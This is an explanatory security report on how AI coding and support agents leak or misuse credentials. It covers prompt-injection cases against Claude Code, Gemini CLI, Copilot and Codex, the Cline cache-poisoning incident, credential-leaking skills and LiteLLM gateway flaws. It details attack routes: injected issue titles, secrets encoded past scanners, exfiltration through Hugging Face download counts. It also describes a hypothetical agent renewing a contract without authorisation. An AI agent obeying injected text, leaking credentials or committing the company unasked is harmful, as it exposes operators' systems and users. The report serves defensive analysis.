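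Common software for building agents leaves this gap open by default. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, examined the public source code of LangChain and LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the payment company Stripe's Agent Toolkit. All of them let developers choose which tools an agent has. (Mellafe Zuvic calls this capability gating, which has little to do with Hardy's capabilities.) None of them checks by default whether the company has approved the values in a call, such as the account that will receive a payment. In a test with a simulated payment system, he gave LangChain a call that redirected a merchant's payouts to an unapproved account, and LangChain carried it out. He wrote the call himself, so the test doesn't show how often a model would make one. Developers can add the check, and he presents this as a job left to them rather than as a bug in the software.

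### A deputy that can be given a new goal

The comparison with the compiler fails because the compiler followed fixed code. Its user could choose where the debugging output went, but could not make the compiler read the billing records or send them to someone. An injected instruction can change the agent's goal, and the model then works out which tools to use and in what order. *Silent Egress* (2026) adds that the attacker doesn't need to know the format of the requests, because the model fills in the details. It also says that a traditional deputy is unsure which party it is serving, while an agent cannot reliably distinguish what its own user wanted from instructions in a fetched page.

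This weakens Hardy's solution. The compiler's code determined which capability it used for each purpose. An agent with one capability for reading a private file and another for posting a reply could still follow an instruction to copy the file into the reply, and both uses would be valid. Capabilities therefore help only to the extent that something other than the model decides which ones the agent receives. For example, when the report is about invoices, the harness could give the agent access only to the invoice code.

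An agent can also exceed its task when no attacker is involved. In OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a hypothetical invoice agent notices that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that work can continue. The vendor and the amount may both be permitted, but nobody authorised the agent to commit the company to a contract. Conventional software would stop because its rules don't include renewals.

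The agent is a safer deputy in one respect, because a model may refuse to overwrite the billing file, whereas the compiler would have done so every time. Mellafe Zuvic reports tests of 27 models with attacks worded as part of the task. The 15 flagship models attempted the unauthorised action in 19% of trials on average, and the 12 cheaper models in 60%. Rates for individual models ranged from 0% to 100%.

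### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, offers a test that a company can apply without predicting what a model will do. An outsider can steal data through an agent, he argues, if the agent combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. The argument has four premises:

1. The agent can read data that the attacker cannot. This is often the reason for connecting it.
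2. The attacker can put text in front of the model, for example in an email or a bug report.
3. The model may obey that text.
4. The agent can send data somewhere that the attacker can see. Almost any web request will do, including one that loads an image.

Willison treats the third premise as a fact about all current models, so he does not list it among the three properties. The premise requires only that attacks sometimes work, so lower attack success rates against recent models do not refute it. Willison considers a filter that stops 95% of attacks a failure, since an attacker can keep trying. He recommends removing one of the three properties and thinks the agent's ability to send data out is usually the easiest to remove.

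As evidence, Willison lists more than a dozen commercial products on which researchers had demonstrated such thefts. Most of the vendors responded by blocking the route the data took out. The list shows that the attack works on real products, but not how often criminals use it. The ticket agent has all three properties through the hosting service alone, because it reads public reports, opens private code and posts replies there. Willison found the same combination in GitHub's own MCP server.

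Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on this argument. Until models can reliably detect and refuse injected instructions, it advises, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data;
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

"Changing state" covers any lasting change, such as deleting a file or making a payment, so Meta's rule addresses damage as well as theft. Willison tells people who combine tools themselves to avoid combining all three properties entirely, while Meta permits it if a person approves the agent's actions or the company has "another reliable means of validation". Meta also counts properties per session, so an agent may give up one property to gain another.

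To follow the rule, the software company could let the ticket agent read only reports from people the company trusts, remove the agent's access to private code and customer records, or have an employee approve every reply and change.

### Damage without a way out

A bug report might cause the ticket agent to delete part of the private repository. The company would lose work even though no data had left it. Willison (2025) accepts in *New prompt injection papers* that his test covers only theft, and he welcomes Meta's addition of changing state. Others have since extended his third property to cover damage. *ASTELD* (2026), which discusses the personal agent OpenClaw, describes the property as the ability to communicate with external services and act on them, and includes installing software among the possible harms.

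Willison also objected that Meta's diagram marked the combination of A and C as "safe", since an agent that reads hostile text and can change things may do harm without seeing any private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B includes every sensitive system, so an agent without B can only change things that do not matter, as in a tight sandbox. Meta also replaced "safe" with "lower risk".

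The reply is sound, but a company must first decide which systems are sensitive, and only then count an agent's properties. If the ticket agent lost its access to the repository and the database but could still post replies, it would seem to have only A and C. Yet an outsider could make it post a false security notice in the company's name, and customers might act on it. If the company counts the public page as a sensitive system for this reason, the ability to post gives the agent both B and C, and it may no longer read strangers' reports unsupervised.

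### Safe parts that are unsafe together

Suppose the software company splits the work between two agents. One reads public reports and saves summaries in an internal file, but has no access to anything sensitive. The other uses the repository token to prepare new releases and reads only internal files. Each agent has two of Meta's properties, but a hostile sentence in a report can still be copied into a summary, which the agent with the token then reads. The attack on the coding tool Cline combined workflows in a similar way.

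*Runaway Reaction* (2026) states the problem formally for skills, the packaged abilities that developers add to agents. Two skills that are safe together are also safe separately, but the reverse does not hold, because together they allow sequences of actions that neither allows alone. This follows almost directly from the definitions, but it explains why a company that vets skills one at a time can miss the danger. *AgentRFC* (2026) describes the equivalent for tools, in which one server passes on text from a second server, which the agent trusts only because it trusts the first.

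*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) goes further by constructing agents that are harmless with most partners and unsafe with one. It proves that any list of approved agents that includes every agent from a harmless pair must then also include both agents from an unsafe pair. The proof does not rule out a stricter list that excludes some harmless agents, and a cautious company might accept that restriction.

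A monitor that reads every agent's context could count properties across the whole system, but *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* points out that the agents may belong to different organisations. Meta's example of an internal coding agent filters data by author. This filter would catch the hostile sentence only if the company's records traced the summary back to the customer instead of naming the first agent as its author. Designs that track where data came from are meant to preserve that link. Starting a new session doesn't help if the new session reads a file that the old one wrote.

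### Agents that need all three

A support agent is not much use if it cannot read customers' messages, look anything up or reply. Meta concedes that some desirable agents do not fit its rule well, especially those that run in the background, where asking a person is disruptive or ineffective.

Meta suggests separating the properties in time. An agent could research a problem on the open internet, then lose its ability to communicate before it gains access to internal systems. This would suit an engineer who reads the result privately, but not the ticket agent, which has to answer in public after it has seen the private code.

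Another option is to have people supervise the agent, but there is little evidence that they do this well. Willison (2026) discusses a study that Anthropic published in August, in which 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous command among Claude Code's ordinary permission requests. Only 13.6% refused it. Employees protecting their own company's systems may be more careful than paid testers, but they would have to refuse far more often for approval to count as reliable.

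Anthropic's alternative is auto mode, in which Claude Code runs actions without asking the user and blocks those it judges harmful. It would have stopped 89% of the same commands. In a separate test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. Willison agrees that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval, but he wants more independent confirmation and doubts that it could catch a malicious software package when a project's documentation includes instructions to run it. The 720 attempts also covered only 72 scenarios. If weaknesses are concentrated in particular scenarios, as in other tests of Claude, about 4% of scenarios could be vulnerable even though no attempt succeeded in these 72.

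The remaining option is to accept a less useful agent. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT restricts outgoing requests so that injected instructions have fewer ways to send data out, though the instructions can still affect the answers. OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, said the mode was not meant for everyone and recommended it to people at higher risk.

### Disclosure and misuse

Outsiders can benefit from an agent's credential in two ways, which call for different defences. In credential disclosure, an outsider obtains the credential itself. Suppose the sandbox can read the configuration file that holds the ticket agent's repository token, and a customer's hostile report leads the agent to print that file in its reply. The customer can then use the token from any computer until it expires or the company revokes it, and the harness can neither control nor log that use.

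In credential misuse, an outsider makes the agent use a credential that the outsider never sees. An example is the customer whose report gets the ticket agent to publish a private source file. The customer obtains the file but not the token, so they need the agent again to get another file.

Keeping the token away from the agent prevents the agent from disclosing it. Anthropic argues that a credential that never enters a sandbox cannot leak from it, whether through a user, an attacker or the model. But the agent could still publish the source file without seeing the token if another component adds the token to the request. To prevent that misuse, the company has to narrow what the token permits or check each action. Requiring approval for the reply would keep the file off the public page, but as OpenAI notes of a similar agent, approval does not undo the fact that the agent has read the file,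 and the data may still leave by another permitted route.

Disclosure and misuse also require different responses. Revoking a disclosed token ends the outsider's access, unless they have already used it to create other access. After misuse, replacing the token doesn't help while the agent still obeys the same kind of report, so the company has to stop or restrict the agent. One request can also cause both problems. If the published source file contains a database password saved by a developer, the agent has misused the repository token and disclosed the password.

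## How a credential reaches an outsider

Suppose again that a hostile bug report makes the ticket agent print its configuration file in a public reply. For the repository token in that file to reach the customer, four things have to happen in order:

1. The credential is within reach, meaning that the agent, or a program the agent can start, is able to read it.
2. The agent or that program reads it.
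3. Its value enters an output, which is anything the agent writes, posts or sends.
4. An outsider reads that output.

Each step depends on the one before, so blocking any of them stops the disclosure. The agent cannot read the token if the company keeps it on a machine that the sandbox cannot contact, or if the harness refuses the call that opens the file. If the agent does read the token and includes it in a reply, a filter can remove it before the customer sees it. If the reply goes only to an engineer, the token has been exposed inside the company, but no outsider has it.

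For one credential and one output, the probability of disclosure is

P = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄,

where each factor is the chance of that step once the earlier ones have happened. If one factor is zero, so is the product. A measure that only lowers a factor, such as training the model to resist injected instructions, lowers the product in proportion, and the attacker can try again.

The formula covers a single route, but an agent with four credentials and six kinds of output has 24 routes. A filter on public replies does not stop a credential from reaching a log, so a block at the third or fourth step has to cover every output, including any the company has overlooked. Putting a credential out of the agent's reach closes every route that starts from it.

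A credential can reach an outsider without passing through the model. If an injected instruction leads the agent to install a malicious package, the package can read the credential from an environment variable and send it out. A filter on the model's context or replies would miss the leak because the credential never appears in either.

### The outputs

| Output | How a credential can get into it | Who can read it |
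|---|---|---|
| Reply | The model quotes a file or the result of a command | The person who asked, or everyone if the agent answers in public |
| Public comment | The harness posts the model's findings under an issue or pull request | Anyone |
| Commit | The agent saves the value in a file and adds the file to the repository | Anyone who can see the repository and its history |
| Log | A program prints the value while it runs | Administrators and, in many public projects, anyone |
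| Request address | The agent puts the value in the address of a page it fetches, or chooses addresses according to the value | The owner of the site, and sometimes the public |
| Tool argument | The model passes the value to an MCP server | The server's operator and anyone who can see what the server stores |

Companies are most likely to overlook logs and request addresses, because agents produce them as a by-product of other work. In Anthropic's phishing exercise, for example, the cloud credentials went out in a request to an outside address. An output can also be more public than the people who set it up realise. The Hacker News (2026) describes an example workflow for Claude Code that put Claude's task summaries on a page anyone could open, and many projects had copied the workflow.

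### Comment and Control

Many of the documented cases involve GitHub Actions, a service that runs a project's automated jobs, called workflows, on temporary machines. A workflow can start whenever something happens in the repository, such as a stranger opening an issue (a bug report or request). Maintainers store the credentials a workflow needs with GitHub, which passes them to the machine. Microsoft (2026) points out that when a project adds an agent to a workflow, the agent may read text from outsiders on the same machine that holds the credentials and tools. Microsoft adds that such set-ups are not necessarily careless.

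In April 2026 the security researcher Aonan Guan, working with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University, showed that an attacker could make three widely used agents publish their credentials on GitHub. *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (Guan, 2026) names the attack after "command and control", the channel through which attackers direct machines they have taken over. The attacker puts instructions in a GitHub title or comment, and the agent posts the credentials in another comment or a commit, so the attacker needs no server.

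The first agent was Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, which checks pull requests for security faults. Its harness passed all its environment variables, including the Anthropic key and a GitHub token, to the program that runs Claude. It also put the pull request's title straight into the prompt and did not limit Claude's tools. An instruction in the title led Claude to run a command that displayed the variables. Claude reported the output as a security finding, and the harness posted the report as a comment. The values also appeared in the workflow's log, which Guan considers the stealthier route because maintainers rarely look there.

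Google's Gemini CLI Action, which answers issues and does routine coding, disclosed its key in a similar way. Instructions in an issue's title and comments led the agent to post the complete Gemini key as a public comment.

GitHub's Copilot agent was harder to attack. A maintainer first had to assign the issue to Copilot, so Guan hid the instructions in a part of the issue that GitHub does not display. GitHub had also added three protections, each of which acts on a different step:

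- A filter removed sensitive variables from the process that runs the agent's commands. Other processes on the machine kept them, and the agent's commands could inspect those processes, so the credentials were still within reach.
- A scanner checked each commit for text that looks like a GitHub token. Copilot saved the values in an encoded form that the scanner did not recognise.
- A firewall limited which sites the agent could contact. GitHub was one of the permitted sites, since the agent's job is to send commits there, and the attacker could read the commit in the resulting pull request.

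Guan recovered four credentials this way, including a personal access token. Each of the three successive defences covered only part of its step.

By default, GitHub does not give secrets to workflows triggered by a pull request from a fork (an outsider's copy of the repository). The attack on Claude Code Security Review therefore works only on projects that have chosen to supply secrets to these workflows. Guan says such projects exist but does not say how many.

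### The vendors' responses and the missing advisories

All three companies confirmed the findings. Anthropic rated its case 9.4 out of 10 for severity, paid $100, blocked the command Guan had used and added warnings to its documentation. It said the product "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". Google paid $1,337. GitHub first closed the report as a known issue that it could not reproduce. It reopened the report when Guan supplied evidence from Copilot's code, and paid $500. GitHub described the exposure as a known limitation of the design and said it was looking for ways to restrict it further.

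SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* includes Guan's assessment of the fixes. Google added warnings to the agent's instructions but did not change its tools. Anthropic blocked a single command, but Guan says other commands can read the same information. He did not attempt a full attack on the repaired version. If he is right, Google made the second step less likely, Anthropic closed one way of carrying it out, and neither moved the credentials.

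The dispute is about who should have been told. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* reports that none of the three companies, including Microsoft, which owns GitHub, published an advisory or assigned a CVE, a public identifier that scanning tools use to warn people about vulnerable versions of a program. Guan told The Register that some users have set their systems to stay on a vulnerable version, and that without an advisory they "may never know they are vulnerable – or under attack".

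His complaint is strongest against Anthropic, which had called the flaw critical and changed the code, so there was an older version to warn people about. GitHub had no repaired version to recommend, and a CVE suits a design limitation less well, but GitHub could have published a notice advising maintainers to check which issues they had assigned to Copilot. Companies do treat some such flaws as suitable for a CVE. OSV's *Claude Code Action*, an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, lists one for a flaw in Anthropic's more general GitHub agent. That agent loaded tool settings from a stranger's pull request and switched on every MCP server they listed, which let the stranger run code in the same environment as the workflow's secrets.

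### Three rounds of fixes

That more general agent, Claude Code Action, is also the subject of findings by Elad Meged of Novee Security, who disclosed them in late July 2026 and presented the details at the Black Hat security conference in August. He tested agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on the companies' own repositories with the default settings, so a customer's configuration could not explain the results.

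In the first round, nobody was there to approve the agent's commands, so the harness checked each one with 23 tests for hidden instructions to the operating system. *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* (Witts, 2026) explains that one Git command passed because the tests treated an option in it as harmless text. Git, the program that manages the code's history, treated the option as the location of a program and ran that program. The attacker could then run any code on a machine that held the workflow's secrets.

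Anthropic responded by removing the agent's general access to the command line. But Claude Code still ran certain read-only commands without asking, and Meged found some that could open files outside the project, including one that held the secrets. The workflow then published the secrets in a report of tool results. According to Meged, Anthropic at first replied that it had never intended the restriction on reading as a security barrier, but that it would be interested in a way to get data out. When he showed one, Anthropic closed the published report.

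The agent could still read the secrets but had no obvious way to send them out. Meged's third route was the tool that fetches web pages, which needs permission to contact a site unless the site is on an approved list. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026), an advisory from Spain's national cyber security institute, says the list included all of Hugging Face, a site where anyone can publish AI models. Hugging Face counts certain requests as downloads and displays the totals. Meged could therefore encode a secret in public download counts by making the agent fetch some of the attacker's pages and not others. Developers trust Hugging Face, but strangers write much of what is on it. Rules on outgoing traffic have the same problem with other approved destinations.

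Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* quotes Meged as saying the final route involved "no outbound connection to an attacker, no writes, no logs". A company that watched only for those signs would have missed the leak, but INCIBE lists the flaw's severity as medium. The flaw affected versions of Claude Code from 0.2.54 until 2.1.163. Unlike the flaws in Comment and Control, it received a CVE, in June 2026.

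Anthropic's first fix limited what the agent could run, and its second blocked one of the agent's outputs. The agent could still reach the secrets after each fix, so Meged needed only a new way to read them or a new place to put them. He says that the fixes were not careless and that each closed the hole he had reported. He is more critical of the bounties, arguing that paying for each bug separately suggests the matter is closed when the underlying exposure remains. Meged builds automated attack-testing tools for a living, so he has an interest in concluding that vendors' own checks are not enough, but the companies' fixes support his individual findings.

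GMO Flatt Security found a different weakness in the same product. One mode checked that a human user had triggered the workflow, but another did not, so an outsider could trigger workflows with their own text. The Hacker News describes a related flaw in which someone with permission to edit issues could change a trusted user's issue after it had started the workflow but before Claude read it. The harness had checked the author before the edit, so the check did not cover the changed text.

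### Gemini CLI and Codex

Google's Gemini CLI kept its secrets in a parent process and ran the agent's commands in a child process, which received a copy of the environment without them. Meged found that the child could use the operating system to read the parent's environment from memory. Guan had already found the same mistake in Copilot. Both products removed the secrets from the place where the agent would normally look but left them on the same machine, under the same user's permissions.

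Help Net Security reports that the harness also failed to enforce one of the operator's restrictions when the agent ran a command, even though Meged was using the settings Google recommends for untrusted text. Google gave the finding the maximum severity score of 10 and redesigned the agent's rules about what to trust. Meged prefers this redesign to a series of patches because it treats the problem as structural.

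OpenAI's case involved a workflow with two stages. In the first, an instance of its coding agent Codex read a stranger's issue and classified it, without access to any important credential. A program then checked the classification, and a second instance with more authority acted on it. Both instances used the same working folder. Meged got the first instance to write a file of instructions there, which the second loaded as if the project's maintainers had written it. The program had checked only the classification, not the files in the folder. OpenAI split the workflow into separate jobs that do not share a folder.

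In terms of the four steps, the Codex attack brings a credential within reach of an outsider's instructions, and the credential could then be disclosed or misused.

### The Cline incident

In the Cline case, an outsider used a stolen credential against real users. Cline is an open-source coding agent with more than five million installations, by its own count. On 21 December 2025 its maintainers added a workflow in which Claude read each new issue and wrote a first response. Anyone with a GitHub account could start the workflow by opening an issue, and Claude could run commands on the machine that ran the workflow.

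The maintainers had limited this workflow's credentials. Rizwan (2026) says in *Post-mortem*, the company's account of the incident, that the workflow could read the repository and write on issues but could not change code. The tokens for publishing new versions of Cline belonged to a separate workflow that released a test version every night.

The two workflows shared a cache, where GitHub stores files so that workflows don't have to download the same packages each time. Both workflows kept their packages there under the same name (Willison, 2026). Code running in the issue workflow could replace those packages with altered ones. The release workflow would load them that night and run the attacker's code in the same environment as the publishing tokens.

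Anyone who examined only the issue workflow would therefore have thought the first step was blocked, but the cache made it possible. At the second step, the altered package would read the tokens without passing them through any model. It could then complete the third and fourth steps by sending the tokens in an ordinary network request to a server that the attacker controlled.

Cline's tokens for publishing the test version of its software could also publish the full product. Two of the three sites where Cline distributes the software tie each token to a publisher, so it works for all of that publisher's products. The third, the JavaScript package registry npm, ties each token to a package, and Cline used the same package for both versions.

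The security researcher Adnan Khan found the weakness in late December and reported it privately on 1 January 2026. He followed up on 8 January, 18 January and 7 February without getting a substantive reply, then published it on 9 February. Cline removed the workflow within 30 minutes and began to replace its credentials. It replaced two of the publishing tokens, but for npm it deleted the wrong token and left the exposed one active. Staff checked npm's management page, which showed no active tokens but did not list the exposed one.

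On 10 February an anonymous person wrote to Khan claiming to hold credentials for Cline that still worked. Khan passed this on, and Cline answered the next day that it had revoked everything. At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, someone used the npm token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* includes a report that the monitoring service StepSecurity detected the release 14 minutes later. The unauthorised release was live for about eight hours, until Cline published a corrected version at 11:23 a.m. Cline then revoked the right token.

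The release contained the normal program plus an instruction to install the agent OpenClaw. Rizwan points out that OpenClaw is a legitimate project and says that no malicious code reached anyone. That is a fair description of the contents, but whoever held the token could have published anything.

### What is known about Cline and what people have inferred

In *Clinejection* (2026), Khan demonstrated the first part of the attack on a copy of Cline's repository. He opened an issue with an injected instruction in its title, and Claude ran his code in every attempt. He used his own model key and says he did no overt testing on Cline's real repository. He described the rest of the attack based on the workflows' settings and did not report carrying it out against Cline, though he had used the cache technique successfully in other projects.

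Cline confirmed that the issue workflow was vulnerable to injected instructions and shared a cache with the release workflow, which could have let an attacker reach the publishing tokens. It also confirmed that an exposed npm token had remained active and that an unauthorised party used it to publish the release. Cline compared the files and found that the main program was identical to the previous version. It found no other unauthorised releases among those it audited.

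Explanations of how the publisher got the token are still inferences. Khan found nightly release runs that failed between 31 January and 3 February with an unusual error, which his own published tool for altering caches can produce. He concluded that someone had probably tampered with the cache and thought the issue workflow was the most obvious way in, though he said this was unclear. He only presumed that the person behind the February release had exploited the same flaw. Rizwan describes what an attacker "could" do with the cache and does not identify the issue that started the attack.

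Other accounts are more definite. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) says that an unknown actor exploited the same flaw, whereas the AI Incident Database writes "reportedly exploited". The inference that the flaw was exploited is good, because the workflow was open for seven weeks, the traces are consistent with this route, and the stolen token was one that the route would have exposed. However, the case does not prove that an injected instruction led to the release.

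The number of people affected is also uncertain. *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* gives the usual figure in its title, but about 4,000 is better understood as a number of downloads, since automated builds also download packages and one developer may do so several times. The figure is plausible as a download count because the security firm Socket put the package's normal traffic at around 90,000 downloads a week, or about 4,300 in eight hours. Rizwan gives no number and calls the effect on users low.

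### How often credentials leak

Demonstrations show that a leak is possible with a particular version and configuration. Khan's attack succeeded every time against Claude Opus 4.5, although most single attempts against the model failed in Gray Swan's tests. The two results are compatible because Khan could tailor his text to one known workflow, in which installing a package might look like part of the task. Neither result shows how many projects have such a workflow or how many people attack them. PointGuard AI's *GitHub Issues Turn AI Coding Agents Against CI/CD* notes that no widespread exploitation of Meged's findings had been confirmed when he disclosed them.

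Known incidents give only a minimum count of leaks. Nobody can say how much higher the true number is, because the cases that come to light are unrepresentative. The theft from Cline became public because somebody published a release in the company's name. A thief who quietly ran up charges on a stolen model key, or kept the token for later, would have been much harder to notice.

*How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined a random sample of 17,022 skills from the 170,226 in a snapshot of the marketplace SkillsMP taken on 12 February 2026. Searches of the text and code narrowed the sample to 3,156 candidates. The researchers ran each candidate with Claude Code in an isolated container that held fake, traceable credentials. They ran it three times on its advertised task and three times with hostile text in the material it processed. Of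 the candidates, 1,427 did something suspicious, and three reviewers compared the behaviour of each of these with its documentation.

In the sample, 520 skills (3.1%) leaked credentials. Reviewers judged 437 of them careless and 83 malicious. The careless skills contained 1,371 problems, of which 1,007 (73.5%) came from logging. Typically, a developer had added a line that prints a token to check that the code works and had forgotten to remove it. In an ordinary program, the token would appear on the developer's screen, but an agent's harness adds it to the context, where the model can repeat it to anyone who asks.

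A token in the context has not yet reached an outsider. Chen and colleagues count a credential as leaked if it appears in any channel that the skill did not declare or need, which can happen after the second or third step. The 3.1% can therefore include skills whose credentials no outsider obtained. Credentials clearly do reach an outsider in two groups: 107 skills with credentials written into their published files, and 68 that send credentials to an attacker. Even if the groups do not overlap, they make up about 1% of the sample.

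The study also reports that 466 of the 520 skills leaked during normal execution, which is hard to reconcile with its own classification. It lists 237 skills that leaked when exposed to hostile text but in at most one of the three ordinary runs. That leaves 283 that leaked regularly in ordinary use, of which 83 were malicious. The remaining 200, or 1.2% of the sample, are the best estimate from these data of how many skills leak repeatedly with no attacker involved. The true share could be higher, because the code analysis covered only Python and JavaScript and could not follow a credential copied from one variable to another. Other marketplaces may have higher or lower rates.

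Chen and colleagues recommend that harnesses remove anything that looks like a credential before printed output enters the context. Guan's attack on Copilot shows how an attacker can get around such a filter by encoding the value. A forgotten debugging line usually prints the token unencoded, so the filter should work much better against accidental leaks.

Developers were publishing secrets long before they used AI agents. Chen and colleagues cite academic studies that found 142,479 passwords across 64,045 GitHub repositories, and 84,491 leaked credentials in 413,775 mini-apps, which are small programs that run inside a larger app. These studies cover published code in general and do not report separately on agents' configuration files. mr-nhi, a moderator on a site that sells courses on securing non-human accounts, says that 3.2% of commits made with Claude Code contain secrets. This figure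 comes from a forum post, which is a weak source, and secrets committed to a private repository may never reach an outsider.

About 72% of the skill problems involving hardcoded credentials came from projects whose commit messages mentioned AI coding tools. Chen and colleagues suggest that these tools spread insecure habits. This may be true, but the figure needs to be compared with the share for skills without such problems, since most people who write agent skills probably use AI tools.

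After the researchers reported their findings, developers fixed 91.6% of the cases with hardcoded credentials. More than 50 independent copies of the repositories still contained credentials that developers had removed from the originals. Deleting a credential from the original does not remove it from the copies, so the developer also has to revoke it.

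## AI gateways

An AI gateway keeps model providers' keys in one place and gives each agent a substitute key that only the gateway accepts. If a provider's key leaks, the company can revoke it and replace it once, in the gateway, rather than in every program that used it. But an attacker who compromises the gateway could obtain all the provider keys.

### Model gateways, tool gateways and web proxies

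A model gateway forwards requests to model providers and holds the keys for paid access to their models. A tool gateway, or MCP gateway, forwards tool calls to MCP servers and returns the results. It may hold tokens and passwords for the company's own systems. LiteLLM can serve as both, but the ticket agent has only a model gateway.

A model gateway ends the agent's encrypted connection, reads the request, and opens a second connection to the provider with a different credential. It must be able to read the request to swap the credential and calculate the cost. As *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) points out, every prompt, response, tool input and tool output therefore exists in plain text inside the gateway while it handles the request. When a site uses encryption, an ordinary web proxy usually forwards data that it cannot read, and users log in to the site with their own credentials.

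Some companies also run web proxies that decrypt traffic to look for malware. These proxies can read as much as a gateway can, but they don't normally store credentials for the sites that employees visit.

### How a gateway handles a request

In LiteLLM, the substitute is a virtual key, which belongs to a user, a team or both. LiteLLM looks up the key in its database to see what its owner may do and how much of the budget is left, then chooses an account with a model provider to handle the request. LiteLLM records the cost when the answer comes back.

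Choosing the account for each request is called routing. A gateway may spread requests over several accounts, switch to another when one fails, or keep a whole session on the same one. Some products also use "routing" to mean choosing which model suits a question, which is a separate function.

Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM* describes three roles in the LiteLLM gateway. An ordinary user can call models and create or delete their own virtual keys, an organisation's administrator manages one organisation, and a full administrator controls the whole gateway. A master key gives full administrator rights to anyone who presents it. Full administrators can also add their own code, for example to check every request for forbidden content, and LiteLLM runs that code on its own machine.

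### The argument over concentrating keys

If a hostile bug report made the ticket agent disclose its virtual key, an outsider could use the key to call models at the company's expense, but only until the budget ran out or an administrator revoked the key. The provider's key would be safe, and every other agent would keep working. The gateway's log would show which key was used for the unusual requests. However, LiteLLM does not tie keys to a particular source by default (Clark, 2026, *CVE-2026-42208*), so the outsider could use the stolen key from their own computer if the gateway was open to the internet.

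The case against gateways is that one break-in can expose everything they hold. According to Obsidian Security, that includes the master key, the database password, the keys for every model provider, the credentials for connected tools and the content of conversations. A gateway's logs help investigators, but they also contain a second copy of the private code and customer records that agents have read.

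Suppose a company has *N* agents, each holding a separate provider key with a chance *p* of leaking in a year. The company can expect *Np* keys to leak each year. If it moves all the keys to a gateway with a yearly chance *q* of a complete break-in, which would expose all *N* keys, the expected number is *Nq*. The gateway therefore reduces the expected number of leaked keys whenever *q* is smaller than *p*, regardless of the number of agents.

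With 30 agents and both chances at 2%, the company expects to lose 0.6 keys either way, but the spread of outcomes is very different. With separate keys, it has a 45% chance of losing at least one (1 − 0.98^30) and almost no chance of losing all thirty. With the gateway, it has a 2% chance of losing all thirty and otherwise loses none. A company that could cope with one stolen key but not with thirty might reasonably keep them separate. If all its agents would otherwise share a single provider key, the gateway is clearly better, because it cuts the chance of losing that key from 45% to 2%.

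The calculation assumes that leaks are independent, which is too favourable to separate keys, because thirty agents running the same software can all have the same flaw. It also leaves out what else a gateway stores. Nobody has good estimates of *p* or *q*, but LiteLLM's record in 2026 shows several ways a break-in can happen.

### LiteLLM in 2026

LiteLLM, open-source software from the company BerriAI, offers a common interface to more than 100 model providers. The cloud security company Wiz found it in roughly a third of the cloud environments in its data.

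| Made public | Kind of flaw | Access an attacker needed | What it exposed | Affected versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 March | Malicious code in published packages | None to the victim's systems | Credentials on any machine that ran the code | 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 |
| 20 April (CVE-2026-42208) | SQL injection | A network connection to the gateway | The gateway's database | 1.81.16 to 1.83.6 |
| April (CVE-2026-42271) | Command injection | Any valid virtual key | The gateway's machine | 1.74.2 to 1.83.6 |
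| 11 June (Obsidian's chain) | Missing permission checks | An ordinary user's account | Administrator rights, then the machine | Before 1.83.14 |
| 8 July (CVE-2026-59822) | Authentication bypass | A network connection to the gateway | Tools that the company had left open to all users | Before 1.84.0 |
| 9 September (Wiz's scan) | Unchanged default master key | A network connection to the gateway | Administrator rights | Any installation that kept the default |

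### The poisoned packages of 24 March

At 10:39 UTC on 24 March, someone published a malicious version of LiteLLM on PyPI, the public site for Python packages. A second followed at 10:52, according to FutureSearch, which first reported the problem to PyPI. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) explains that the code searched each machine for environment variables, cloud credentials, database passwords and other keys, then sent them to a web address that looked like LiteLLM's own. The second version also contained a file that Python runs automatically when it starts, so a program that never used LiteLLM could set off the theft.

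LiteLLM believes the attack began with Trivy, a security scanner that it ran while building new versions, and that the attackers may have taken over a maintainer's PyPI account. Wiz's *Three’s a Crowd* attributes the packages to TeamPCP, a group behind a series of attacks on open-source projects. As in the Cline case, the attackers needed only the ability to publish under a trusted name and could then wait for others to install the packages.

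Accounts differ on how long the packages were available. LiteLLM says PyPI quarantined them after about 40 minutes, but NHS Digital, the technology body of England's health service, said in an alert that the quarantine came at 13:38 UTC, almost three hours after the first upload. Despite its shorter estimate, LiteLLM advises anyone who installed or upgraded the package before 16:00 to check their systems. A company deciding whether to replace its credentials should use the 16:00 cutoff.

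The gateway's official ready-made image was not affected, because it pins its dependencies to fixed versions instead of installing the newest ones. The malicious code threatened anyone who installed the LiteLLM package without pinning its version, including people whose other software installed it for them, and many of them may not have been running a gateway. The incident is therefore weaker evidence against gateways than it first appears. But the code could do far more damage in a gateway than in an ordinary program.

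### CVE-2026-42208 and the 36 hours

A gateway checks keys from senders it has not yet authenticated, so anyone who can connect can exploit a flaw in that check. The LiteLLM gateway inserted the key it received directly into an SQL command, so an outsider could use SQL injection to read its database. NVD's *CVE-2026-42208 Detail*, in the US government's vulnerability database, gives GitHub's severity score of 9.3 out of 10 and adds that an attacker might also have been able to change the data. OSV's *GHSA-r75f-5x8p-qvmc* (2026) also lists a score of 9.8 from an older version of the scoring system.

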